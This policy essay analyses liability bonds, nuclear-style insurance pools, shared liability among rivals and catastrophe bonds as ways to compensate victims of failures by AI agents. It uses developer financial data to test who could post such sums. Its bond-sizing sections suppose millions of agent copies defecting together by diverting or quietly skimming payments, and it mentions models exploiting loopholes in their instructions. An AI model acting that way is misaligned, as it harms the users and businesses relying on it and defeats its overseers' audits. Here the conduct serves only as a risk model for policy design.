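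The next Congress could reverse a promise of no bailout, and the promise would be hard to keep if the alternative were a week without a service that hospitals rely on. Sacks's argument that other companies would step in holds only if customers can switch, and after the Fable 5 shutdown most of the programmers Hua studied moved to another model from the same company. Schneier and Sanders may be closer to what a government would do, which is to keep the service running and let the owners take the losses.

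Schiff also briefly mentions how one failure could cause the other. AI companies may become liable for the damage their agents do, on top of their debts. A developer already short of cash could go bankrupt over one bad update, leaving its victims in line behind its lenders just as its customers were pressing the government to keep it open. With a bond held by a third party, the victims could at least collect whether or not the developer survived, and the government would not have to rescue the company to get them paid.

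## Could a developer post enough?

A bond cannot pay victims more than the developer posted. Bank supervisors set the G-SIB surcharge by estimating the damage a failure would do. A simpler starting point for agents is the amount they could gain by breaking their commitments.

### Sizing the bond

Suppose a single agent could gain *g* by breaking a promise, for instance by sending a supplier's payment somewhere else. Let *p* be the probability that the third party holding the bond, *B*, then establishes the breach and takes the bond. If the agent's side keeps the gain either way, breaking the promise is worth *g* − *pB* on average, so it has no expected gain once *B* reaches *g*/*p*. If the third party also recovers the gain whenever it establishes a breach, the agent's side keeps *g* only with probability 1 − *p*. Breaking the promise is then worth (1 − *p*)*g* − *pB* on average, and a bond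 of *g*(1 − *p*)/*p* is enough.

With *n* instances of one model, the safe assumption is correlated defection. Their gains add up to *ng*, and one bond has to outweigh them all:

*B* ≥ *ng*/*p*, if defectors keep their gains

*B* ≥ *ng*(1 − *p*)/*p*, if the third party recovers the gains

Suppose a developer has 2 million agents running and each could gain $5,000, for a total of $10 billion. The $5,000 is invented, but the number of agents is plausible. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that Anthropic wants Claude to become millions of autonomous collaborators on assignments lasting weeks.

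| Chance of forfeiture (*p*) | Bond if gains are kept | Bond if gains are recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $11.1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 0.5 | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| 0.1 | $100 billion | $90 billion |
| 0.01 | $1 trillion | $990 billion |

Recovering the gains from a breach takes $10 billion off the bond whatever the chance of forfeiture. That is most of the bond when the third party nearly always catches defectors and hardly any of it when it rarely does. The chance of forfeiture matters far more, since raising it from one in ten to one in two cuts the bond by $80 billion. Logs and audits that make breaches easy to prove could therefore be worth more than a very large reserve. Franzen notes that Anthropic warned in its filing that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace with its agents, which would lower *p*.

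The chance of proving a defection probably also depends on how the agents defect. If all 2 million emptied an account on the same morning, someone would notice, and the bond might need to be only $11 billion. If each skimmed $50, the total gain would be $100 million, but with a one-in-a-hundred chance of proving it, the bond would still have to be $10 billion. A regulator who considered only the obvious case could set the bond too low for thefts that are harder to detect.

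The $20 billion is $10,000 for each agent, and most of it comes from assuming that the agents defect together. If 1 percent of them broke their promises in a given month, independently of one another, a shared reserve of roughly $200 million would cover that month's forfeitures.

### The developer's side of the sum

These formulas assume that whoever decides to defect loses the bond. With a developer's bond, a copy of the model would decide whether to defect, but the developer would lose the money. The copy owns nothing, and nobody knows whether the prospect of its developer's loss would influence it. The developer decides how much to spend on preventing defection.

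A safeguard saves the developer money on average if its yearly cost is less than the bond multiplied by the reduction in the yearly chance of forfeiture. If the bond is $20 billion and better testing would cut that chance from 2 percent to 1 percent, the testing would save the developer an average of $200 million a year, so the developer would pay up to that much a year for it.

The chance of forfeiture is the chance of a mass defection multiplied by *p*. In the example, where *p* is 0.5, the testing must have cut the chance of a mass defection from 4 percent to 2 percent. If *p* were 0.1, the bond would be $100 billion, but the same testing would cut the chance of forfeiture only from 0.4 to 0.2 percent, and the saving would again be $200 million. Because *p* cancels out, a bond of *ng*/*p* gives the developer the same incentive as having to pay out the agents' whole gain every time they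 defected, whether or not anyone proved it.

That is still too little if the victims lose more than the agents gain. If a $10 billion theft costs other people $30 billion in missed payrolls and repairs, halving its probability from 4 to 2 percent is worth $600 million to everyone together, but the developer would spend at most $200 million to do so. The right incentive would require a $60 billion bond. The smaller bond in the last column of the table gives the developer even less incentive, because recovering the agents' gains costs the developer nothing. With $10 billion at stake, the developer would spend no more than $100 million.

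A developer can also make forfeiture less likely by making defections harder to prove, which may be cheaper than preventing them. The third party would therefore need its own copy of the agents' records.

Safeguards can reduce sales as well as take up engineering time. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). That is roughly $1 billion of the $16.3 billion it earned in the first half of 2026. Its adjusted profit margin was about 10 percent, so screening out these customers earlier would have reduced its profit by about $100 million in those six months. Over a year, that would use up the $200 million saving in the example.

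### When the assets are smaller than the bond

This assumes that the developer has $20 billion to lose. Suppose it has $8 billion and the regulator accepts a promise to pay the rest. A forfeiture then costs the developer only $8 billion, because it can't lose more than it owns. The same testing saves it only $80 million a year, so it won't pay the $150 million it would have paid before. With $1 billion in assets, it would spend no more than $10 million. Shavell's utility has the same limit on what it can lose from a nuclear accident.

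A regulator could require the money up front. At $10,000 per agent, the developer with $8 billion could then deploy only 800,000 agents until it found more money. The bond would therefore limit the developer's growth, which might appeal more to people who worry about its size than to its customers.

The developer might instead borrow the missing $12 billion. If the bond were forfeited, the developer would lose its $8 billion and default on the loan, so its incentive to test would again be only $80 million. But the lender has $12 billion at risk. If the lender can see that testing has halved the danger, it can lower the interest rate by one percentage point, which saves the developer another $120 million and restores the full $200 million incentive. If the lender can't tell, it will charge the same rate either way and the incentive will stay at $80 million. Shavell's case for compulsory insurance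 likewise depends on insurers being able to observe the precautions taken.

### Three losses for comparison

The closest event so far to a thousand agents failing on one morning was the CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024, which involved no AI model. The security company sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and interrupting hospitals and banks. Parametrix, a firm that insures against cloud outages, estimated that the Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost about $5.4 billion. The true total was higher because the estimate excludes smaller firms and most of the rest of the world. A $20 billion bond would have covered the estimate more than three times over. But the outage was an accident, so the gain *g* was zero, and a bond sized only to deter defection would also have been zero. A regulator who wanted to compensate the victims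 would have had to size the bond to the harm.

Theft is the opposite case, with a large gain and few agents. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in digital currency from the exchange Bybit, most of which was never recovered. That is $750 for each of the 2 million agents in the example, but a single agent with authority over one large account could cause the same loss. A bond proportional to the number of agents would not reflect this risk, which is another reason to measure the money they can move.

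Damage from a catastrophe could be far greater. Friedman uses two disasters for comparison. A $100 billion bond would cover four-fifths of the damage from Hurricane Katrina and about 0.6 percent of what the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States. Neither is a forecast of what AI will do, but Friedman suggests that someone might use an AI system to spread a worse virus, or to attack infrastructure and cause wider damage than the hurricane did.

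Friedman's conclusion that no AI company could pay for such events holds even for the richest. Anthropic's share offering values it at $1.5 trillion, and OpenAI has been seeking investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. At those valuations, the two companies together would be worth about a sixth of the pandemic's cost, and they would be worth much less by the time they had to pay.

### What the developers have

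Trout ran a version of this test in 2025, asking whether a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt each developer. That was roughly the most that commercial insurers seemed able to cover for a single company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon passed easily, since each had net assets and yearly revenues in the hundreds of billions. Most of the startups failed the test, and their main assets, such as algorithms, reputation and staff who could leave for a rival, would have been hard to sell in bankruptcy. Trout thought Anthropic might avoid bankruptcy by raising more money and was unsure about OpenAI, whose backers might invest more or rush to withdraw.

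At the time, Anthropic was valued at about $60 billion and OpenAI at $300 billion. Both figures are now out of date, and the gap between them has since widened.

Anthropic's financial position changed greatly in 2026. By its own account (Anthropic, 2026), the company raised $65 billion in May, then about $91.6 billion from its stock market listing in November and about $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to seven technology companies, before expenses. The total is about $182.6 billion in six months. According to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026), at the end of June, before the listing, Anthropic already held more cash than Microsoft or any other company outside banking except Google and Berkshire Hathaway.

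Anthropic could post $20 billion now, using about a sixth of what it raised in November. Its filing shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but Nolan attributes $72.4 billion of that to a non-cash accounting charge, recorded because notes that could convert into shares had risen in value. Its operating loss was $693 million, and operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash.

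Anthropic could not easily post $100 billion, because it has already promised the money elsewhere. Its commitments for computing power total $518 billion (Almazora 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). Williams calculates that the company needs yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup this spending. Revenue grew from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third, so growth is very fast but slowing. A $100 billion bond would tie up 85 percent of the November money while the company still had to pay for chips.

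OpenAI is short of cash even though investors value it at more than a trillion dollars. It expects to burn $45 billion this year, about 80 percent more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027 (Dina 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). Its operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion according to Landymore (2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*) and $13.5 billion according to Dina, whose figure includes pay in shares, which may explain the difference.

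As a private company, OpenAI doesn't have to publish its cash balance, but its fundraising gives some idea of how much it could post. It has been trying to close a $20 billion round and has given investors more time. By early November it had reportedly raised $11 billion of new money (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). It also has no credit rating from the main agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. A $20 billion bond would therefore use up the whole round, or more than five months of cash burn. That is only 1.6 percent of OpenAI's valuation, but a valuation is what investors think the whole company is worth, and the third party would want something it could pay out.

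Alphabet and Microsoft are much better placed because they earn large profits from other businesses. Alphabet made about $132 billion in 2025 and Microsoft about $102 billion in its financial year to June 2025, so $20 billion is about two months' profit for either company. But Google also announced a plan in June to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Both companies could post $100 billion if they had to, probably by borrowing and spending less on data centres.

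Trout's remaining special case was xAI, which had little revenue but the backing of Elon Musk. It now belongs to his rocket company SpaceX, which Nolan reports was worth $1.77 trillion when it went public in June. SpaceX's shareholders may not have expected to back xAI's commitments.

A bond that grows with the number of agents deployed is less of a threat to the small developers on Trout's list than a flat one. At $10,000 per agent, a company with 50,000 agents would need to post $500 million. That is a lot for a startup, but it is the same amount per agent that the market leader would post, and a flat $20 billion bond would put the company out of business.

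### Collateral that fails with the model

Developers with valuable shares but little cash will naturally offer shares as collateral. A third party should refuse them because they carry wrong-way risk, the danger that collateral loses its value in the event it is meant to cover. A developer's shares are worth most when its models work well and the bond isn't needed.

At the $83 listing price reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026), a $20 billion bond in Anthropic's shares would require about 240 million shares. If a mass failure of Anthropic's agents cut the price by 40 percent, those shares would be worth $12 billion. The third party would have to sell them during the crisis, and selling more than a fifth as many shares as the company sold in its public offering would push the price down further.

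The usual remedy is to ask for more collateral than the sum it secures. The developer would have to pledge $33 billion of shares to have $20 billion left after a 40 percent fall, or $100 billion to have the same amount left after an 80 percent fall. If the company went bankrupt, no margin would be enough. Nobody can learn the right margin from ordinary trading either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose from about $82 to more than $110 in the week to December 1, and the only cause it suggests is that the company was joining large share indexes. A rise of a third when nothing had gone wrong with the models shows little about how the price would move if something did.

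The third party could demand extra collateral whenever the shares fell, but the developer would then have to come up with more just when raising money was hardest. Similar demands helped bring down AIG in 2008, when its trading partners wanted more cash as mortgage securities lost value.

Guarantees from business partners have a milder form of the same weakness. The buyers in Anthropic's private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and TSMC, most of which sell it chips or computing power. If one of them guaranteed Anthropic's bond, a disaster would reduce the value of its Anthropic shares and its orders from Anthropic just as the guarantee fell due. Another AI developer's shares would be no better as collateral, since models from different companies share some faults and a disaster at one would frighten investors in all of them. The prices of chips and data centres also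 depend on demand for AI.

Future revenue can't back the bond either. Nolan reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that nearly half of its revenue flows through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a few of these customers or marketplaces suspended the model after a serious failure, much of the income meant to compensate victims could stop.

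That leaves cash and short-term government debt.

### What it costs to lock the money up

A bond held in government debt still earns interest, so its yearly cost is the gap between that interest and the return the developer's investors expect. For a fast-growing AI company, the gap might be 5 to 10 percentage points. The table compares the yearly cost with third-quarter 2026 revenue multiplied by four, which is $67 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI.

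| Bond | Yearly cost | Share of Anthropic's revenue | Share of OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $1–2 billion | 1.5–3% | 2.5–5% |
| $100 billion | $5–10 billion | 7–15% | 12.5–25% |

The smaller bond costs $500 to $1,000 per agent per year, which a business that has handed a bookkeeper's work to an agent could easily afford. The larger bond would cost $2,500 to $5,000 per agent per year, which would put off many customers. Raising the chance of proving a breach from 0.1 to 0.5 would save $4 billion to $8 billion a year, enough for a developer to hire a great many auditors.

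The figures are probably too high for a company that can raise money freely. Economists make this point when banks complain about the cost of capital. Holding $20 billion in safe government debt makes a firm slightly safer, so its investors should accept a slightly lower return, and much of the apparent gap disappears. The remaining costs are fees, taxes on the interest and the risk of forfeiture. Forfeiture isn't a cost to society, because the money goes to the victims.

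The argument works much better for Anthropic than for OpenAI. A company struggling to raise $20 billion for any purpose can't assume that investors will provide another $20 billion to buy government debt. It would have to give up computing power to raise the money, and the cost would be whatever that computing power would have earned. The same bond could therefore cost the weaker company more and strengthen the leader's position.

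### Would the money change anything?

Trout doubts that the sums much affect how developers behave, at least the largest ones. Trout's gut feeling is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act very differently if their companies had to carry $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of a major accident. The judgment-proof model counts only the assets a firm has now. It leaves out the profits the firm hopes to make, what it would lose by going bankrupt, and everything its leaders want besides money. Trout thinks the race for market share distorts leaders' decisions more.

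The numbers support this when the safeguard is a delay. Suppose that releasing a new model a month late would cost a $1.25 trillion company 1 percent of its value, or $12.5 billion. The $20 billion bond made a safeguard worth $200 million to the developer, which would justify a delay of about twelve hours. For a full month's delay to be worthwhile with the same reduction in risk, the bond would have to be $1.25 trillion, the company's entire value.

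There is also evidence that some leaders weigh considerations other than money, which a bond would not affect. Friedman quotes Musk explaining that he was slow to pursue AI and humanoid robots until he decided that they were coming whether or not he took part, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

A financial penalty on Anthropic would be only loosely linked to its leaders' decisions, because it would affect them indirectly. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that elects most of the board and a single share, held by a company the seven founders set up, that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Neither the trust's shares nor the founders' special share has any claim on profits. The founders also own ordinary shares, which would lose value, but the company's legal duty to consider the people its conduct affects might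 do more to make it careful than any bond.

But Trout's question is about a company that has to hold cash. Making a rich company keep $20 billion in its own account wouldn't change its behavior much, because it could already have paid and it still keeps the money unless a court orders otherwise. A bond is different if the third party holding it can pay out as soon as someone proves a defined breach, without a court having to find negligence. If a bond raised a developer's chance of having to pay for a $20 billion disaster from 10 percent to 50 percent, safeguards against that disaster would be five times as valuable to the developer, however rich it was.

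The charge can also rise with each additional agent deployed. A charge of $500 a year per agent, or more for agents with riskier permissions, would give a developer reason to limit what its agents may do and to release them gradually. The race may influence these decisions less than it influences when to train the next model.

Another reply is that a rule for every developer would ease competitive pressure a little. Friedman describes how a company that diverts money and computing power to safety loses ground to rivals that don't. If every developer had a bond at stake, each would have the same reason to buy the $150 million safeguard, and none would fall behind by buying it. This argument is weaker to the extent that rivals escape the rule, as foreign companies and developers of open-weight models probably would.

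Trout seems right about the biggest decisions, such as whether to build a more capable model or hold one back for months. No plausible bond is large enough to affect them, and direct limits on what a developer may release would work better. But a bond does seem to give developers a reason to pay for safeguards that cost tens or hundreds of millions, and Trout's argument against this rests on an intuition about two chief executives. A bond would also pay victims even if it changed nobody's conduct.

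### Who could cover what

In the table, each loss falls on one developer and leaves the others unharmed. "Yes" means the developer could find the money in safe assets without endangering itself.

| Scenario | Sum | Anthropic | OpenAI | Alphabet or Microsoft | Developer with $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft the size of Bybit's | $1.5 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | A third of it |
| Outage the size of CrowdStrike's | $5.4 billion | Yes | Yes, at the price of six weeks' cash burn | Yes | A tenth of it |
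| 2 million agents, *p* = 0.5, gains recovered | $10 billion | Yes | Only with most of what it has recently raised | Yes | No |
| 2 million agents, *p* = 0.5, gains kept | $20 billion | Yes | Only if its current funding round succeeds | Yes, about two months' profit | No |
| 2 million agents, *p* = 0.1 | $90–100 billion | Only by giving up much of its planned computing power | No | Probably, with borrowing | No |
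| Damage the size of Katrina's | $125 billion | No, or only with new investors | No | Perhaps, over a year or more | No |
| Damage the size of the pandemic's | $16 trillion | No | No | No | No |

A regulator could reasonably require the largest developers to post a bond of up to $20 billion, although OpenAI would need time to build it up. Only companies that made their fortunes in search, advertising and office software could post the next two amounts in the table. Above about $20 billion, most of the money would have to come from someone other than the developer whose model failed.

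## Spreading the cost: nuclear pools, shared liability and catastrophe bonds

Owners of American nuclear power plants promise to pay for accidents at each other's plants. When the industry began, electric utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers did not want to cover a risk with no record of losses. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the industry can owe for an accident and settles in advance who pays up to that limit.

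### What a reactor owner owes for someone else's accident

Ordinary insurance pays first when a nuclear accident harms the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that each site must have $500 million of this coverage, which cost an average of $1.5 million per site in 2025. One pool of insurance companies, American Nuclear Insurers, sells all the policies and will pay at most $500 million over a site's lifetime.

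If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of every large reactor in the country share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, no matter whose reactor failed. The scheme covers 95 reactors, so this second layer comes to $15 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the total for one accident at $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with a possible 5 percent surcharge, which is the same for every reactor regardless of size. The owners pay the second layer only after an accident, at no more than $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting all of it would take nearly seven years.

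Under the act, owners must take on all liability for nuclear damage to the public, and after a severe release of radiation they lose most of their legal defences. In return, their liability is capped at $16.3 billion. Congress decides what to do about any damage above that, and the act does not specify where the money would come from.

The largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. By the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, insurance money was available, and adjusters advanced living expenses to the families who left. The insurers had $140 million of coverage and paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, the last of them in 2003. The record is good evidence that the insured layer pays promptly. It can't show how readily companies would pay billions for a competitor's accident, because no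 accident has ever reached the second layer.

An owner's share of the second layer is proportional to the number of reactors it owns, whereas a bank's surcharge rises faster than the bank's size. Constellation, the largest nuclear company in the United States, has interests in 25 reactors, equivalent to about 21 whole ones. According to Constellation Energy's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, the company could owe about $3.5 billion for a single accident anywhere in the country, with at most $520 million due in one year. A company with one reactor could owe $166 million, with at most $24.7 million due in one year. An owner's share does not depend on how well it runs its reactors.

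Counting units can be awkward even in an industry with only 95 of them. Under the act, a plant made up of several small reactors can count as one. Six 120-megawatt reactors counted this way would owe $165.9 million in total instead of $995.6 million. A pool that charged AI developers by the agent would also need counting rules, because a developer can often split one agent's job among ten or give ten agents' jobs to one.

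A promise to pay later is much cheaper than a bond, since the money stays in the business until somebody needs it. But one accident may hurt everyone who made the promise. Japan eventually shut down all its reactors after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. If the United States did the same after an accident, reactor owners would owe payments for the second layer just as their plants stopped earning. AI developers would be more exposed to this risk, because models from different developers share some faults and a regulator might suspend several at once.

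### Rivals who pay for each other

Friedman would apply a similar principle to the companies building the most capable AI models. Under "shared residual liability", a developer whose model causes a catastrophe pays as much as it can, and the other leading developers pay the rest. The scheme is modeled on the guaranty associations in American states, in which the surviving insurers pay the claims of an insurer that has gone bankrupt.

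Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which Friedman would estimate from its computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI. A safer company is meant to owe less, which would give developers a reason to become safer. But a developer would lower these three numbers by becoming smaller, not by testing its models more carefully. A footprint score would have the same limitation, though it would at least measure what depends on the developer, such as how many payrolls its models handle. The number of parameters shows very little about that.

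Friedman's main hope is that developers would watch each other. A company that may have to pay for a rival's disaster has reason to care how the rival tests its models. Friedman expects developers to agree on safety practices and outside audits, and to share more tools that detect and restrain dangerous behaviour. At present a developer has little to gain from making such tools, because rivals can copy them.

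Suppose a developer would owe $7 billion if a rival's model caused a catastrophe, and the chance of that is 1 percent a year. A tool that halved the chance would be worth $35 million a year to the developer, even if only the rival used it. If the tool already exists, giving it away makes sense. But monitoring costs money and needs the rival's cooperation, and each of the other developers would prefer that someone else paid for it. A rival's collapse would also send its customers to the survivors, which could be worth more than the $7 billion.

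The agreements could also harm competition. Companies that meet to discuss safety tests can discuss prices, or choose tests that only they can afford. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal under American antitrust law but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. The exemption would have to be narrow, because shared liability would give established companies a new reason to keep small competitors out: they might have to cover damages that a newcomer with little money couldn't pay.

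A careful developer could also end up paying for a careless one. Friedman's simplest safeguard is that other developers pay only once the responsible company has nothing left, which is how the guaranty associations work. This stops a company from passing on costs it can still pay. But it also means the company must fail first, and Friedman worries that it might have been close to a safety breakthrough, or that less scrupulous buyers might get its staff and technology. The others could instead cover losses above a fixed sum and treat their payments as loans. That would be fairer to them in principle, but a company that has just caused a catastrophe may not be able to repay much.

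To the objection that sharing costs encourages recklessness, Friedman replies that developers already share the cost of their disasters with the public. Under the new rule the cost would fall on rivals, who are in a better position to object. This is persuasive, but the scheme depends on courts finding developers liable in the first place. If a company expects to owe nothing, its rivals have no reason to watch it, and it has no reason to insure. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a state report about AI, Weil and Arnold (2025) similarly argue that insurance is unlikely to work without liability.

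### Selling the risk to investors

Investors, rather than rival developers, could take on the risk. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI. A catastrophe bond is a loan that investors lose if a stated disaster happens, unlike the bonds discussed so far, in which a developer puts up its own money. Insurers have long used catastrophe bonds to cover hurricanes and earthquakes.

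The developer would set up a separate legal entity to sell bonds to investors. The entity would keep the investors' money in safe assets while the developer paid them a yearly sum, called the coupon. If the disaster covered by the bond happened, the entity would release some or all of the money to cover the damage. If it did not, the investors would get their money back when the bond ended. This avoids wrong-way risk, because the fund does not depend on the developer's shares or survival.

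Reti and Weil guess that investors would lose 2 percent of their money in an average year. Because the risk is new and hard to model, investors would want the expected loss plus four to six times that amount, which makes a coupon of 10 to 14 percent. They suppose that five large laboratories would each pay $10 million a year, since the laboratories already spend hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance. That $50 million a year would support $350 million to $500 million of bonds. With government mandates and more confidence among investors, they think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

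The first figure depends on the guess of $10 million, an amount Anthropic now earns in less than 90 minutes. Developers could pay much more, so the limit would be how much risk investors were willing to take, which nobody has tested. If the market reached $5 billion, it could cover a quarter of a $20 billion bond.

Catastrophe bonds would probably cost a rich developer more than posting its own money. The coupon on $20 billion of bonds would be $2 billion to $2.8 billion a year. Locking up $20 billion of its own would cost $1 billion to $2 billion a year by the estimates in the last section, and the developer would also forfeit an average of $400 million a year if the chance of losing the money were also 2 percent. But a company short of cash, as OpenAI is, could find $2.8 billion more easily than $20 billion.

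Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes have nothing to do with the stock market. An AI disaster large enough to trigger a payout would probably also push down the shares of AI companies, which many of the same investors own. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares while collecting the coupon. That should work for hedge funds, but investors would pass the cost of this protection on to developers through a higher coupon.

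The contract must also define the disaster. Reti and Weil consider three kinds of trigger:

- A court award is accurate, but victims could wait years for it.
- A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, allows quick payment if someone can choose the right event in advance.
- A total for losses across the whole industry avoids arguments about whose model was responsible, but spreads the cost of one developer's carelessness over all of them.

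They suggest a combination in which a measurable event moves the money into escrow and a court's finding of liability releases it. For agents that pay suppliers, the value of payments misdirected in one week might be a workable measure. A trigger for a slow theft that nobody noticed would be much harder to write.

Like insurance, a catastrophe bond weakens the developer's reason to prevent the disaster. To counter this, Reti and Weil propose a coupon that varies with an independent index of each developer's safety practices. If better testing cut the yearly chance of a payout from 2 percent to 1 percent, and investors still wanted a premium of five times the expected loss on top of the expected loss itself, the coupon would fall from 12 to 6 percent. On $20 billion of bonds, that would save the developer $1.2 billion a year, six times the $200 million by which the average loss would fall.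 The developer would save nothing if the index missed the improvement. Several organisations already test models for dangerous abilities, but nobody has yet turned their results into a score that investors could price.

A related proposal for "AI risk bonds" targets everyday failures of current systems, such as persistent false statements or a model exploiting a loophole in its instructions. Each developer would choose its own trigger before selling the bond. The reasoning is that outsiders cannot foresee how a model will fail, and any official list of failures would soon be out of date. Investors would demand a higher return if the trigger were vague, lenient or narrow, which would push developers to write better triggers.

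Investors in a catastrophe bond may demand a higher return if its trigger is vague, because they dislike uncertainty. But they lose money when the trigger is met, so they will accept a lower return for a narrow trigger that is unlikely to be met. A developer could therefore get the cheapest bond by choosing a disaster that almost never happens, and victims of other disasters, who have no part in the sale, would get nothing from it. Developers may know more about how their models could fail, but someone who represents the victims has to set the trigger.

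### One insurer for a handful of developers

Reti and Weil turned to investors because ordinary insurers cannot cover losses this large. The biggest property and casualty policies that Trout could find, for airlines and nuclear operators, have limits in the low billions. Some companies hold several of these policies, so Trout puts the ceiling for any one company at $20 billion. Insurers offer limits that high only for risks they know well. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few would cover AI catastrophes up to a few hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. He expects that none would sell coverage much above $500 million.

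Existing insurance policies exclude almost all catastrophes. Trout thinks they almost certainly exclude events such as war, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy enough coverage for lawsuits over much smaller harms. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that insurers' retreat may also hold back businesses that use AI.

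Trout would therefore require insurance only from the few frontier developers and only for named catastrophes. Each would need a policy of about $2 billion or more, and the insurer could not exclude biological weapons, infrastructure failures or dangers from the wide use of agents. At an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Large developers could pay that, but no insurer would currently sell them the policy.

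The alternative is a mandate that covers many companies, with limits of about $100 million and many exclusions. Insurers could easily meet it, but Trout expects it to achieve little. They would compete for customers, set rough prices and adjust them after losses, which is a poor method for disasters that may happen only once. Google and Microsoft would insure themselves through captives, which are insurance companies they own. Trout's mandate would not accept captives, because a captive is not independent of its parent and would do nothing to restrain it.

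To create the missing supply, Trout suggests that developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government could force insurance companies to offer the coverage together. The nuclear industry has both a joint pool of insurance companies, American Nuclear Insurers, and a mutual that covers damage to the plants themselves. Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, also expects developers to insure one another, as many of the largest American law firms do even though they compete for clients.

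Five or six developers are far too few to even out the risk of a catastrophe, and Trout agrees that pooling does not work well for rare disasters. The mutual's purpose would be inspection. An insurer that could lose billions has reason to hire engineers, borrow staff from the developers, model possible accidents and refuse coverage to anyone who ignores its rules. As the only insurer, it would also keep the benefit of any safety research it paid for, because no rival could wait for a customer to become safer and then offer it a lower price.

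Trout's best evidence comes from nuclear power. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious reactor accident about once in 400 years of operation, while a recent government report had estimated once in 20,000. Later accident records showed that the insurers were much closer. Their prices for individual plants also agree fairly well with official safety reports. Trout credits insurers with a good part of the industry's safety improvement since then, but the government tightened supervision over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to insurers.

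Insurers did far worse with dangers they had not thought about. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, most commercial policies covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and afterwards the price of a given amount of coverage for one Chicago airport rose more than 275-fold. Trout concludes that a mandate should name the catastrophes it covers, since insurers price a danger reasonably well once they know they are exposed to it.

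A single insurer could also hold safety back. Where victims must prove negligence, courts tend to compare a company's conduct with normal practice in its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry can keep claims down by keeping normal practice undemanding, so it may bring the worst developers up to that standard without raising it. To avoid this, Trout proposes making developers liable for catastrophes whether or not they were careless, as nuclear operators in effect are.

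Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers will price AI coverage in ways that make developers safer. According to Trout, they draw on the record of cyber insurance, where insurers have struggled to tell careful companies from careless ones. Insurers can also reduce claims by paying for better lawyers. After some computer break-ins, insurers' lawyers have kept outside investigators from giving the victim company a full account, so that the account could not be used as evidence in court. This reduced the company's risk of losing a lawsuit but made it more likely to suffer the same attack again.

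Trout accepts much of this but replies that insurers can require specific precautions even when they cannot price them, as cyber insurers now do with a second login step. Trout adds that a premium based only on a company's size and the industries it serves still discourages it from deploying too widely. Such a premium amounts to a footprint surcharge collected by an insurance company. If Schwarcz and Wolff are right that insurers can't see how careful a developer is, an insurance mandate would create about the same incentive as a regulator's formula, and the regulator could set the formula without waiting for insurers to agree to sell coverage.

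### A pool of six developers

A regulator could use a footprint score to set what each developer owes a pool, much as Price-Anderson uses the number of reactors, but with a rate that rises with size. In an example with invented numbers, the regulator gives six developers points for fixed amounts of use, as in the second American method for banks. Each developer posts its own bond of $500 million per point. It also promises the pool $200 million for each of its first 10 points, $400 million for each of the next 10 and $600 million for each point above 20.

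| Developer | Points | Own bond | Most it owes the pool | Pool share at a flat rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | $20 billion | $18 billion | $14 billion |
| B | 25 | $12.5 billion | $9 billion | $8.75 billion |
| C | 15 | $7.5 billion | $4 billion | $5.25 billion |
| D | 10 | $5 billion | $2 billion | $3.5 billion |
| E | 6 | $3 billion | $1.2 billion | $2.1 billion |
| F | 4 | $2 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.4 billion |
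| Total | 100 | $50 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |

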